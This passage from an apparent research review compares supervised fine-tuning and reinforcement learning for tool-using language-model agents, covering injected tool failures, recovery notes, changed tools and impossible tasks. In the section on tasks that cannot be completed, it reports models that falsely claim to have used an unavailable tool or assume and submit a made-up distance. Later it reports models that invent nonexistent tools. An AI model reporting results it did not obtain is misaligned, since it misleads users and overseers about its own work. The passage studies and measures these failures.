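| SFT, then RLOO | no | 50.6% | 66.6% |
| SFT | yes | 35.8% | 73.7% |
| SFT, then RLOO | yes | 56.6% | 74.0% |
| SFT, then DAPO | yes | 66.0% | 76.6% |

With the calculator available, DAPO added 30.2 points to the score for one attempt but only 2.9 points to the score for 16 attempts. Adding the calculator to RLOO raised the one-attempt score by 6.0 points and the 16-attempt score by 7.4. In this experiment, RL improved single attempts much more than the tool did, but the tool did more to widen the range of puzzles that the model could solve at all.

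Xu and Wang found that RL helped most on puzzles for which the model already produced some correct answers. Puzzles with no correct answers remained difficult because there were no successful rollouts to reinforce. DAPO discards groups in which all rollouts succeed or all fail, which removed 60.7% of the groups. RL still reduced the share of puzzles with no correct answer in 16 attempts. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) similarly cites a theoretical result that, in many settings, RL can succeed only if the starting model already covers the desired solutions well.

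### Whether the tool itself extends what a model can solve

Lin and Xu prove that adding a tool can make practically impossible solutions possible. Their proof imagines a tool that returns a random string of m bits for each input and always returns the same string for the same input. A model with the tool can look the string up. A model without it has to guess, and is right with probability 2^−m, which for 20 bits is about one in a million. If the two models are otherwise identical, then

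P(solution without the tool) = P(solution with the tool) × 2^−m.

A flight lookup is similar: without the tool, the model can only guess tomorrow's departure time.

The second argument concerns length. A Python program that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, while checking them one by one in text would take many millions, so a model would run out of context even if it could in principle do the work in words. However, both arguments are about access to a tool, so they apply equally to a prompted model that can call it.

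Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B with RL to use a Python interpreter and compared it with the original model working in text alone. On 512 very difficult mathematics problems, the trained model's pass@256 was 82.0%, against 68.4% for the original. Of all the problems, 15.4% were solved only by the trained model and 1.8% only by the original. The trained model's advantage was largest on problems suited to computation, but was still about nine points on the most abstract ones. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) also reports that an interpreter raises pass@k, though it helps little in geometry.

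These gains are much larger than RL's four points on bridge questions, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of RL training from that of the interpreter, because one model had both and the other had neither. Testing a prompted Qwen3-8B with the same interpreter would show how much of the gain came from the tool alone.

*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* does separate the two, for the tool that enlarges part of an image. The researchers tested each model throughout training, with and without the tool, and split the change in its score:

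change with the tool = change without the tool + change in the tool's contribution.

Over the whole of training, the tool accounted for 30% of the size of the change in Qwen2.5-VL and 22% in Qwen3-VL. The rest was improvement that also appeared when the models answered without the tool. Models trained without the tool reached almost the same tool-free accuracy as those trained with it (64.4% against 63.6% for Qwen2.5-VL, and 67.8% against 68.1% for Qwen3-VL). Qwen3-VL had already learned to use the tool before this training, and the tool helped it less as it got better at answering without it.

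The tool could have helped with many of the remaining failures. The researchers examined 100 questions that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong without calling the tool, and judged that the model clearly should have called it on 82 of them. On another 99 questions, the model called the tool but still answered wrongly, and in 52 of these it had enlarged the wrong part of the image.

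## What happens when a tool call fails

The claim that prompted models adapt badly is mainly about tools that return errors or false data, but in most of the comparisons so far, the tools worked. Researchers test the claim by making calls fail on purpose, a method called failure injection. They have to decide in advance what counts as a good reaction.

### What a failure demands

The right reaction depends on the cause. *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025), a method for training models to recover from tool failures, matches common error messages with suitable reactions. The table gives the main ones, with examples from the flight question.

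| Error | Suitable reaction | Flight example |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout, server error or overload | Wait, then repeat the call | The airline's server is busy |
| Malformed request | Reread the tool description and correct the call | `date` is now `departure_date` |
| Resource not found | Check the call, then switch to another tool | The airline has withdrawn the lookup |
| Invalid credentials or missing permission | Stop and report the problem | The developer's access has expired |

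One recommendation for server errors is to wait longer after each failed attempt and give up after three or four. A language model can't wait by itself, so the harness has to provide the delay.

All these failures produce an error message, but others are silent. The lookup might return yesterday's status, an empty list of delays or a wrong departure time, all in the normal format. The model can detect a silent failure only if the reply conflicts with other information it has, or if it checks the answer with another call. A model that handles error messages perfectly may therefore still give the user false data.

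Scores on failure tests also depend on which reactions the test rewards. A model that repeats every failed call will look robust if the second attempt always succeeds, but it will score poorly if repeating the call never works.

### One error after the first call

*AgentRobustBench* takes 199 single-turn items from five existing benchmarks and disturbs them in 22 ways. Sixteen of the disturbances change the prompt, for example by adding typos to the request or a misleading tool to the list of tools. The other six make the tool fail, so the harness responds to the model's first call with an error message instead of a result. The model then writes one more response, and a program checks whether it contains the correct call.

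In tests of 21 models, nearly all of them open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, an error lowered the score by roughly 30 percentage points on average. Larger models didn't reliably lose less. Qwen3-32B lost 37.7 points, compared with 29.3 for Qwen3-8B.

These drops can mislead when one model is a trained version of another, because a model that has improved under normal conditions has more accuracy to lose. Subtracting the drop from the normal score gives the accuracy after a failure, averaged over the six errors. For the starting version of Qwen2.5-3B, this is 60.8 − 23.7 = 37.1%. The table shows the same calculation for the other models that can be compared before and after training. ToolRL, the method of Qian and colleagues, rewards single calls for matching a reference.

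| Model | Training | No failure | Drop | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | none (starting model) | 60.8% | 23.7 | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SFT on clean examples | 59.8% | 57.7 | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | ToolRL on clean examples | 63.8% | 31.5 | 32.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | ToolRL on disturbed examples | 64.3% | 23.1 | 41.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | none (starting model) | 57.3% | 20.5 | 36.8% |
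| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ToolRL on clean examples | 70.4% | 37.9 | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | none (starting model) | 51.8% | 17.4 | 34.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | ToolRL on clean examples | 62.8% | 29.6 | 33.2% |

ToolRL raised the normal score in all three pairs, by up to 13 points, but the trained models did slightly worse than the prompted starting models after a failure. The differences of 1.2 to 4.8 points are too small to show that ToolRL made recovery worse, because the 95% intervals for the drops are about seven points either way. RL on clean reference calls clearly improved the calls themselves, but it produced no visible gain over prompting when a call failed.

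This fits ToolRL's single-step design, which gives the model no practice at reacting to an error.

SFT was much worse at recovering from failures. The fine-tuned model recovered from 1.0% to 3.5% of them, depending on the error. It scored about as well as the starting model when tools worked, so testing only with working tools would not have revealed the problem.

Other RL methods gave mixed results. MUA-RL trains models in multi-turn conversations with simulated users. After a failure, its Qwen3-based models scored 44.9% at 8 billion parameters and 46.6% at 32 billion, compared with 38.0% and 37.7% for Qwen3 itself. At 14 billion, however, the trained model scored 42.6%, below Qwen3's 49.8%, which was the highest score of any model in the test. Practice with longer interactions may help, but not consistently.

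### When repeating the call is the wrong answer

The correct call in *AgentRobustBench* never changes, so to get full marks after an error, the model must repeat its original call if it was right and fix it if it was wrong. Even the error for a changed interface is only a message that the tool's response had an unexpected format, so the model doesn't have to rename a parameter as in the flight example.

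This rule makes sense after a timeout, but not after every error. Here are the scores for three versions of Qwen2.5-3B and for OpenAI's o4-mini.

| Error | Starting model | ToolRL, clean | ToolRL, disturbed | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 54.3% | 47.7% | 54.8% | 62.3% |
| Unreadable response | 54.3% | 56.8% | 59.3% | 66.8% |
| Server error | 39.7% | 33.7% | 47.2% | 61.3% |
| Unexpected response format | 35.7% | 38.2% | 45.2% | 52.3% |
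| Too many requests | 19.1% | 7.0% | 19.1% | 7.0% |
| Invalid credentials | 19.6% | 10.6% | 21.6% | 9.5% |

o4-mini did best on the first four errors and very badly on the last two. Its low scores there may reflect good judgement. A service that has just rejected a call because of too many requests will probably reject an immediate repeat, and expired credentials won't start working on the second attempt. A model that explained the problem to the user would get no credit for it.

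Without those two errors, the average over the other four is 46.0% for the starting model, 44.1% after ToolRL on clean examples and 51.6% after ToolRL on disturbed ones. Most of the apparent harm from ToolRL on clean examples therefore came from the two errors for which calling the tool again is questionable, though the other four still show no sign of a benefit from that training.

### How disturbed inputs may teach persistence

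The disturbed training examples included typos, reworded descriptions, duplicate tool names and misleading tools, but no tool errors. The model trained on them lost 23.1 points after a failure, about 27% less than the 31.5 points lost by ordinary ToolRL. The researchers emphasise this comparison, but the prompted starting model lost only 23.7 points. Much of the improvement may therefore come from avoiding a weakness that ordinary ToolRL had introduced.

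The difference between the two trained versions is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001 in an item-by-item comparison). A model trained on a mixture of clean and disturbed examples did about as well, scoring 42.6% after a failure, so replacing all the clean data wasn't necessary.

The ordinary ToolRL model failed in 808 of 1,194 cases, and in 47.0% of those failures it wrote no tool call. The version trained on disturbed examples failed in 702 cases and omitted the call in 34.2% of them. In one case, a customer had asked for a bank balance and supplied an access token. After a timeout, the ordinary model asked for the token again instead of repeating the call.

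Omitted calls fell from about 380 to 240, while wrong calls rose from about 428 to 462. The model thus tried again about 140 more times, for a net gain of about 106 correct responses and 34 more wrong ones.

The researchers conclude that training on difficult inputs made the model more persistent. This may be because altered prompts make a model more likely to give up, while training rewards it for continuing. In one test item, the ordinary ToolRL model decided that no call was appropriate after the researchers reworded a tool description without changing its meaning. Training would still reward the reference call, so giving up on such a prompt would lower the model's score. The model could then learn to make the call anyway, and do the same after tool errors. The experiment doesn't test this mechanism directly.

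A model that keeps trying after a single error may still fail to recover from a longer outage. When the same timeout could recur up to three times, the ordinary ToolRL model's accuracy fell from 47.7% to 14.6%.

### Failures throughout a longer task

*BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) made tools fail repeatedly during longer tasks. Most of the tasks simulate customer service, in which an agent talks to a customer played by another model and uses tools to exchange items, change addresses or cancel orders.

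Each call has a 40% chance of failing in one of nine ways. In six of these, the call has no effect and returns an error message for a timeout, too many requests, a server error, an unreadable response, rejected credentials or a changed interface. In the other three, which are silent, the call takes effect but the reply leaves out important fields, gives an outdated status or changes values by 10% to 25%. Random failures stop after five in one attempt, and the same tool can't fail at random more than twice in a row.

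These failure rates are far higher than most real services would produce, and the researchers describe the setting as a stress test. An attempt with ten tool calls has a 99% chance of at least one failing.

Random failures alone make reactions hard to judge. If a failure happens to clear, an agent that retries blindly looks competent, and if it happens to persist, a sensible retry looks like a mistake. The researchers therefore also control what each attempt requires, using three scenarios:

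- **Retry.** No necessary tool is permanently unavailable, so repeating a failed call can work.
- **Switch.** One tool is unavailable for the whole attempt, but another can provide the same information.
- **No viable path.** Every route to a solution is closed, and the agent should hand the customer over to a person.

All three appear in training. The test scores cover only solvable tasks, because the original benchmarks give no credit for stopping correctly.

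In tests of seven models on ten sets of tasks, failures lowered the score in 69 of the 70 combinations, by as much as 46.7 points. The exception was a six-point gain on a set of only 50 tasks, which is within the noise. Strong models were affected too. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, MiniMax-M2.5 fell from 81.5% to 54.5% and GLM-4.7 fell from 77.5% to 38.5%.

### Recovery notes against training

Chen and colleagues then tried to improve recovery with RL and with a set of notes added to the system prompt. They trained on 937 retail tasks and held out 402 for testing. The table gives the share of held-out tasks that Qwen3-4B solved. In the last column, the agent had five extra tools that offered other ways to find the same information.

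| Model | No failures | Failures, standard tools | Failures, extra tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| RL, no notes in the test prompt | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% |
| Starting model with notes | 65.3% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| RL with notes | 63.9% | 40.8% | 45.5% |

With the standard tools, the notes improved the starting model by 16.8 points and RL improved it by 6.3. The starting model with the notes therefore beat the RL-trained model without them, and combining the notes with RL worked best. None of these changes made much difference when the tools worked, so the gains came from handling failures rather than from better customer service in general.

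Scores with the standard tools had standard deviations of 1.2 to 1.6 points over five repetitions of the test, so the differences are larger than the noise in testing. But each model was trained only once, and another training run might turn out differently.

Notes also had a smaller advantage over training in a larger model, Qwen3-8B. When failures occurred with the standard tools, it solved 33.3% of tasks with neither RL nor notes, 37.4% after RL, 39.3% with notes and 41.4% with both. With the extra tools, RL alone did slightly better than notes alone (42.2% against 41.2%).

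For the result labelled RL, the model had the notes in its prompt throughout training and the researchers removed them only for the test, so the result doesn't show how well RL works without notes. The starting model's ordinary attempts contained too few successful recoveries to learn from, and the notes made retries and switches more common. Ye and colleagues similarly used worked examples to start training and then withdrew them.

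In a separate comparison, the researchers trained the model with plain GRPO and no notes. With tool failures, it solved 23.0% of all 1,339 retail tasks, compared with 23.2% for the starting model and 24.0% for the SFT model. The test included the training tasks, which should have favoured the trained models. But plain GRPO didn't raise the score when there were no failures either (64.9% against 65.3% for the starting model). The run may have taught the model very little, so it is weak evidence that RL can't teach recovery.

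The successful training run also depended on several design choices. Of the 16 rollouts on each task, eight had working tools and eight had failures. The reward gave partial credit for correct actions in unfinished tasks, because otherwise 38% of the training tasks produced no differences in reward. A rollout with four identical calls earned nothing. Even so, without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, training collapsed within 30 iterations and the model repeated itself in over 80% of cases, so the persistence that helps after a timeout can apparently become excessive.

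### What the notes contain

The notes, which Chen and colleagues call Bayesian Tool Memory, have three parts:

- **Success estimates.** For each tool and type of failure, the notes give the share of past attempts that succeeded despite that failure. There are similar estimates for switching from one tool to another.
- **Alternatives.** A list shows which tool can replace which, and whether the replacement returns the same level of detail.
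- **Rules.** The agent should retry at least once, check that a replacement tool has returned everything it needs, and confirm important details before any irreversible action. It should transfer the customer to a person only after trying the other options.

Each success estimate is α / (α + β), where α is the number of successes and β the number of failures, both including their starting values. If both counts start at 1 and 12 of 20 attempts succeed after `get_flight_status` times out, the estimate is 13/22, or 59%. This is the estimated chance that the whole attempt succeeds, not that an immediate retry works, so it also depends on how well the agent handles the rest of the task.

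The estimates can stay fixed or change during the test. In the online version, which produced the results for the 402 held-out tasks, the program updates the counts after each task using the benchmark's score for whether the agent succeeded. A deployed agent may not get that information. For example, an airline's agent can detect that the customer has left the conversation, but it may not find out whether it gave the right departure time.

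The researchers separated the parts of the notes on the full set of 1,339 retail tasks, using the starting model and the standard tools.

| Notes in the prompt | Fixed estimates | Updated estimates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | – |
| Success estimates only | 24.9% | – |
| Rules and alternatives, with uninformative estimates | 33.7% | 40.8% |
| All parts | 37.8% | 41.6% |

Most of the benefit doesn't depend on learning from verdicts. Complete notes with fixed estimates added 14.6 points, and updating them added another 3.8. When nothing changed during the test, the rules and alternatives mattered much more than the estimates. The experiment doesn't show whether the rules or the alternatives helped more.

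Someone still has to prepare the notes, and in this case the developers had to know which tools could replace one another and estimate the success rates from three to five runs over the training tasks. The notes also made attempts longer. With the standard tools and failures, they raised the starting model's average from 10.3 steps to 12.8 and its token use by 57%. Without failures, the starting model had averaged 11.9 steps, and the drop to 10.3 when failures were introduced suggests that it often gave up.

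In one of the researchers' examples, a customer wanted three changes to their orders. The starting model completed two, received an error about a missing field while looking up the third order, and immediately transferred the customer to a person. On the same task, the RL model received an error early on for making too many requests. It repeated the call, got a result and completed all three changes. The two models met different failures, so the example illustrates the change in behaviour but can't measure it.

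The improvement is also larger when tools fail more often. In one test with the standard tools, RL and notes together raised the share of tasks solved from 21.6% to 43.8% when 60% of calls worked normally. When 95% worked, which is closer to ordinary use, the share rose from 53.2% to 62.2%, still a substantial gain.

### Which failures each remedy helped

Results differed widely between types of failure, which the overall scores don't show. The table gives the share of tasks that Qwen3-4B solved when each type occurred. An attempt could include several types, so the rows overlap.

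| Failure | Starting model | With notes | RL with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 12.4% | 32.5% | 38.1% |
| Too many requests | 15.2% | 33.1% | 40.5% |
| Server error | 6.2% | 31.2% | 34.8% |
| Unreadable response | 11.5% | 36.8% | 37.8% |
| Rejected credentials | 13.5% | 25.9% | 36.1% |
| Changed interface | 14.9% | 27.5% | 40.0% |
| Missing data (silent) | 20.6% | 29.1% | 33.6% |
| Outdated data (silent) | 28.9% | 31.6% | 37.0% |
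| False values (silent) | 33.8% | 29.2% | 39.8% |

Notes helped most with the first four failures, adding 18 to 25 points. These failures are easy to recognize and often simple to fix, so the model can easily follow an instruction to retry. RL added only 1 to 7 points more.

RL made a bigger difference, 10 to 13 points, after rejected credentials, changed interfaces and false values. The changed interface is the closest match to the flight example. With false values, the notes alone seem to have made the model slightly worse, perhaps because the rules require it to rely on details from tool replies. Chen and colleagues treat these patterns as descriptive. There are no corresponding scores for the RL model without notes, so it is unclear how much RL alone would help with each failure.

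A model has little to react to when a tool fails silently, unless it has another source of information. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tool Failures*, studied such a case with chest X-rays. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model six diagnostic tools, each of which could return a well-formed but wrong answer. Their GRPO reward included a bonus for being right when most of the tools were wrong, and a penalty for being wrong when most were right.

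The trained model averaged 82.2% accuracy over six datasets, compared with 77.6% for the better of two majority-vote rules and 74.7% for the best single tool. So RL can teach a model when to distrust a tool, at least if other tools disagree with it. Removing the bonus for overruling the majority lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points on three of the datasets, so the bonus accounted for a small part of the gain. Gan and colleagues didn't test the same model prompted to use the six tools without training, so the gain over prompting is unknown.

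### Recovery from supervised examples

The SFT model in *AgentRobustBench* almost never recovered, but it had trained on clean examples. Vuddanti and colleagues argued that SFT can teach recovery if the transcripts contain failures. They introduced failures into transcripts from ToolBench, a large collection of tool-use tasks, cut each transcript at the point of failure, and had GPT-5 write a continuation in which the agent recovered. This gave them more than 50,000 transcripts.

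Their training loss has two parts:

L = L_SFT + λ L_rec.

L_SFT is the usual loss for imitating a transcript. L_rec counts only the tokens after a "Recovery:" label, so the corrective steps get extra weight, set by λ. When the trained model hits an error during use, the system also searches an external bank of more than 55 example failures for the most similar one and applies its recommended action.

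The researchers measured the recovery rate, the share of failures from which the agent recovered. They compared their method with SFT on successful transcripts alone and with their version of CRITIC, which adds feedback while the agent runs. In this version, a second model flags each error and the agent then chooses from a list of prepared recovery actions.

| Model | Starting model | SFT on successes | SFT on recoveries | SFT on recoveries, with example bank | CRITIC |
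|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8% | 32.8% | 61.4% | 89.7% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 37.7% | 33.5% | 73.3% | 94.7% | 81.7% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 51.4% | 81.2% | 96.1% | 89.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8% | 49.2% | 48.6% | 79.8% | 63.4% |

For three of the four models, SFT on recoveries worked far better than SFT on successes. This suggests that the content of the examples matters at least as much as the choice between SFT and RL. For the fourth model, Llama, both kinds of SFT raised the recovery rate by about the same amount.

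The example bank added another 15 to 31 points. Without the example bank, SFT also did worse on recoveries for every model than CRITIC, which supplies recovery actions while the agent runs. As with the notes for the retail agent, specific advice at the moment of failure helped more than training without it. The results don't include a starting model with the example bank, which would show whether the 50,000 transcripts were necessary, or a model trained with RL.

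The recovery rates may be too generous. GPT-5 wrote the recoveries used for training, simulated the tools during the test, and graded the results using guidelines that listed the expected strategies, so a model trained to imitate its recoveries has an advantage. The reported results are also inconsistent for Gemma, whose share of completed tasks is 78.4% in the main table and 87.4% in the text.

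## What happens when tools change or the task cannot be done

In most tests with failing tools, an agent can still succeed by repeating the call or finding another way to do the task. But some changes are permanent. An airline may rename its flight lookup, require a booking code before it returns a status, or shut the service down. If the service is shut down, the agent should tell the user that it can't answer. Training could make all these changes harder to handle if the model has memorised the old tools.

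In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (ICML 2026), Lv, Wu and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B with SFT and another with GRPO, then tested both after changing the tools, the replies or the tasks. They call this problem setting OpenAgent.

### The test

The tasks concern places in Beijing, and twelve tools provide facts such as a place's coordinates, phone number or ticket price. The researchers replaced the real names and phone numbers with random strings so the model couldn't answer from memory. One task gives a phone number and asks for the place's coordinates. No single tool can look up coordinates from a phone number, so the model has to find the name first and use it to get the coordinates. Tasks take one to six steps. The researchers trained the model on 6,050 tasks and tested it on another 880 about different places.

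The SFT transcripts were clean, with every call succeeding. The RL reward was

0.8 × (correct answer) + 0.2 × (correct format),

and an invalid call produced only a basic error code, with no advice on how to fix it.

With the tools unchanged, the starting model solved 29.3% of the test tasks, the SFT model 82.3% and the RL model 91.4%. Both kinds of training had levelled off by then, but the RL model started nine points ahead. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved after each change, averaged where the researchers altered several tools one at a time.

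| Change | Example | Starting model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Synonym for a tool's name | `search_map_coordinates` becomes `lookup_location_latlong` | 27.2 | 78.5 | 90.3 |
| Random code for a tool's name | The same tool becomes `Tool_c3d8` | 22.4 | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| Familiar name, forbidden use | The ticket-price tool now covers service fees only | 20.8 | 49.8 | 68.7 |
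| New rule in a description | The adult discount price is 0.1 times the original, not 0.5 | 29.2 | 72.7 | 92.4 |
| Empty reply | The tool returns nothing, but another route exists | 19.8 | 55.2 | 62.5 |
| Error message | The tool is unavailable, but another route exists | 22.2 | 55.3 | 67.7 |
| Redirection to another tool | The reply names a replacement | 23.1 | 57.3 | 89.1 |
| Redirection to another value | The reply says that `mode` must now be 3 | 29.5 | 57.6 | 83.7 |
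| Reversed order of tools | Coordinates now require the phone number first | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| New domain | Medical registration, with the same structure | 26.8 | 59.2 | 87.8 |
| Irrelevant details in the request | A long greeting surrounds the question | 14.0 | 75.2 | 61.0 |

Most scores cover all 880 tasks, including many that never needed the altered tool, so the losses on affected tasks were larger than they appear. The researchers also replaced the distance calculator with a live driving-distance service, retrained both models and found the same patterns.

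### Names and descriptions

A model that reads the tool descriptions should still be able to use a tool after its name changes. The RL model mostly could, losing about five points when a random code replaced the name, while the SFT model lost 17.

The test with a familiar name is harder because the name and the description conflict. The tool `get_adult_cost_by_name` kept its name, but under its new description it calculated service fees and was forbidden for ticket prices. A tool with an unfamiliar name replaced it for its original purpose. On average, calls to forbidden tools made up 17.7% of the SFT model's calls, compared with 3.8% of the RL model's and 3.7% of the starting model's. RL therefore seems to have preserved, but not improved, the model's tendency to follow tool descriptions, which SFT weakened.

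SFT had a similar effect when the researchers changed a rule. In one example, a tool returned a discounted price of 18.8, which was a tenth of the original price according to the tool's description. The SFT model wrote out the division by 0.1 but answered 94 instead of 188. The RL model scored as well under the new rule as under the old one.

The RL model did worse than the SFT model when the researchers changed the user's request instead of the tools. Adding irrelevant details to the request lowered the RL model's score by 30 points and the SFT model's by 7. So RL did not make the model more robust in general, even within this small set of tasks.

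### Replies that call for a change of plan

Redirection to another value most closely matches the flight example. In one task, the distance tool rejected a call because `mode` had to be 3. The RL model repeated the call with the new value. The SFT model invented a meaning for mode 3, then looked up a phone number the task didn't require.

Lv and colleagues measured how quickly each model adapted with a score that is 1 for an immediate change and shrinks with each repeated invalid attempt:

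score = e^−(n − 1),

where n counts the attempts with the old call. The table gives averages over the three altered tools.

| Reply | Starting model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a replacement tool | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| Gives a new value | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Reports an error without advice | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.37 |

The starting model adapted well when the reply included advice on what to do. SFT removed this ability, which explains much of RL's large advantage over SFT here. After an error without advice, the RL model adapted less well than the starting model, although it still solved far more tasks overall. Its adaptation score reached 0.49 after 80 training steps, then declined as training continued to step 280.

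This weakens the claim that RL teaches a model to adapt. The errors the RL model practiced on came from its own invalid calls, and it never had to work around a tool that had stopped working. As with recovery from ordinary errors, practice seems to help only with the situations that occur in training.

Plain SFT also reduced robustness. The SFT model solved more tasks than the starting model after every change, but it often lost a larger share of its original accuracy. When the reply gave a new value, the SFT model lost 30% of its accuracy and the starting model lost none. In the new domain, the SFT model lost 28%, the starting model 9%, and the RL model 4%.

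### Tools in reverse order

During training, the tools formed a loop in which a place's name led to its coordinates, the coordinates to its phone number, and the phone number back to its name. The researchers then reversed every link, and the tool descriptions reflected the change. To find the coordinates of a named place, a model now had to look up the place's phone number first.

The RL model's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 43.6%, a relative drop of 52%. The SFT model's fell by the same proportion, and the starting model's fell by 31%. Both trained models often behaved as if the old links still existed. The RL model also made fewer calls per task, 1.8 instead of 2.7, although many tasks now needed a different sequence of calls rather than a shorter one.

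The near tie between SFT and RL may be partly due to chance. The SFT model solved 15.1% of the reversed tasks after 600 training steps and 39.7% after 800, although its score with unchanged tools barely moved. Such a large change within one run makes it hard to rank the methods on this test. Still, RL scored no higher than 45% at any of the five stages the researchers tested.

RL did help with a simpler change to the order of steps. When a new tool combined two old steps into one, the RL model used it for 4% to 15% of its calls, depending on the tool, while the SFT model used it for about 1%. However, the starting model used two of the three new tools more often than the RL model did.

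### Tasks that cannot be completed

Lv and colleagues made tasks impossible either by removing necessary information from the question or by making a necessary tool return a fatal error when no other tool could replace it. In both cases, the correct response is to say that the task can't be completed.

After a fatal error, the starting model refused in 12.2% of cases, the SFT model in 0.2%, and the RL model only rarely. The two trained models tended to fail differently. In one example, the distance calculator returned a message that it was unavailable. The SFT model wrote that it had used the calculator and gave a distance of 10,343.2 metres. The RL model wrote that the tool was unavailable, then added "let's assume the distance is approximately 10000 meters" and submitted that figure as its answer. On another attempt, the RL model correctly refused.

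The researchers attribute the RL model's behaviour to its reward, which was based on the assumption that every task has a solution. A simple calculation supports this explanation. Suppose that, given the history, a task has probability q of being impossible and an answer has probability g of being correct. If the reward counted a refusal as correct on impossible tasks, a well-formatted refusal would earn 0.2 + 0.8q on average, and a well-formatted answer would earn 0.2 + 0.8g. Refusing would then earn more than answering whenever q was greater than g. But every training task was solvable, so q was always zero and refusing could never earn more than answering.

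This can't be the whole explanation, because the SFT model was trained without a reward and refused even less often. Its training transcripts contained no refusals for it to imitate. Both models lacked training on impossible tasks.

A direct test would add impossible tasks to the RL training, reward honest refusals, and leave everything else unchanged. Another run could keep only solvable tasks but penalise wrong answers more than refusals. If refusals rose in that run too, it would show that the reward affects refusals even without impossible tasks. Researchers would also need to count refusals on solvable tasks, since a model that always refused would get a perfect score on the impossible ones.

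### What SFT learned from disturbed examples

Lv and colleagues changed the training tasks for SFT. Their method, perturbation-augmented fine-tuning, replaces 30% of the clean transcripts with three kinds of perturbed transcripts. Some contain an unexpected reply, such as a redirection, followed by the right correction. Others contain a fatal error followed by a refusal, and the rest use renamed tools and reworded descriptions.

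The table gives the share of normal accuracy that each model lost, and how often it refused after a fatal error. The third column of losses is probably mislabeled. The study labels it as reversed tool order, but the figures for the starting model and plain SFT exactly match the losses its appendix reports for the new domain.

| Training | Familiar name, forbidden use | Redirection to another tool | New domain (labelled reversed order) | Refusals |
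|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 29.8% | 8.5% | 8.5% | 12.2% |
| Clean SFT | 50.4% | 45.3% | 28.0% | 0.2% |
| SFT with all three kinds | 4.1% | 5.3% | 9.8% | 99.6% |
| Unexpected replies only | 30.1% | 3.2% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Fatal errors only | 38.9% | 36.5% | 31.7% | 99.2% |
| Renamed tools only | 14.9% | 34.2% | 10.6% | 2.1% |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on disturbed examples, without RL, raised refusals from 0.2% to 99.6% and removed most of the other losses. On the test with a forbidden tool, this SFT model lost much less accuracy than the RL model, which lost 29.6%. The training data's coverage may therefore matter as much as the choice between SFT and RL. The comparison isn't quite fair to RL, though, because the researchers never trained an RL model on disturbed tasks.

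Training on examples of unexpected replies almost eliminated the loss from redirections but left refusals at 1.7%. Training on examples of fatal errors raised refusals to 99.2% but did little for the other tests. Correcting a call and stopping after a fatal error seem to be separate skills that each need their own examples.

The training examples cover the same kinds of disturbance as the tests, although the researchers generated them without using the specific test variations. The 99.6% figure therefore shows that the model learned to stop after fatal errors, but not that it would notice missing information in a question. It is also unclear whether disturbed examples help with reversed tool order. The size of the improvement on redirections is uncertain because the reported loss is larger than the losses in the appendix, where plain SFT lost between 21% and 41% depending on the tool.

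### Rewarding "I don't know"

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, ran a test much like the one missing from the OpenAgent study, but with mathematics problems and no tools. They had another model make solvable competition problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary number. They trained with PPO, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer to a solvable problem or for "I don't know" on an unanswerable one.

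After standard RL on solvable problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 8% of a set of unanswerable word problems, down from 30% before. When unanswerable problems made up 10% of the training data, it refused 85%. It then also refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions, a type not included in the training, compared with 9% after standard RL.

This supports the explanation by Lv and colleagues, and shows that RL itself doesn't prevent a model from learning to refuse. The model lost fairly little accuracy. Its score fell from 90% to 85% on school mathematics and from 57% to 50% on a set of 40 competition problems, and stayed at 72% on another set. But the right share of unanswerable problems depends on the model. For a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, 10% had almost no effect, while 30% worked well. All the questions also came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" when appropriate,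 and a user asking for a flight status normally doesn't include one.

The factual test contained only unanswerable questions, so the 99% figure doesn't show whether the model could tell them from answerable ones. An airline agent trained this way would need to be tested on both kinds.

### Is reasoning to blame?

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *The Reasoning Trap*. They argue that training a model to reason before it acts makes it more likely to invent tools. They asked questions that required a specific tool, such as what time it is in a particular village, and gave the model either no tools or an irrelevant one. They counted a response as a hallucination if the model invented a tool or used the irrelevant one.

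They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on tool-use tasks, with and without a written reasoning step before each call.

| Model | Hallucinations with no tool | Hallucinations with an irrelevant tool | Training-task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| RL without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| RL with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase in hallucinations is most closely associated with reasoning, rather than with RL in general. But the model trained without reasoning also improved much less at its task. RL may have changed that model less overall, so the difference in hallucinations may not come from reasoning alone. Training on mathematics without tools also increased hallucinations, so practice at calling tools can't be the only cause. Both results are compatible with the explanation that hallucinations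 increase because the rewards never favour stopping.

The same RL model improved from 13.6% to 23.5% on multi-turn BFCL, so a developer who checked only this score would miss its much higher rate of invented tools.

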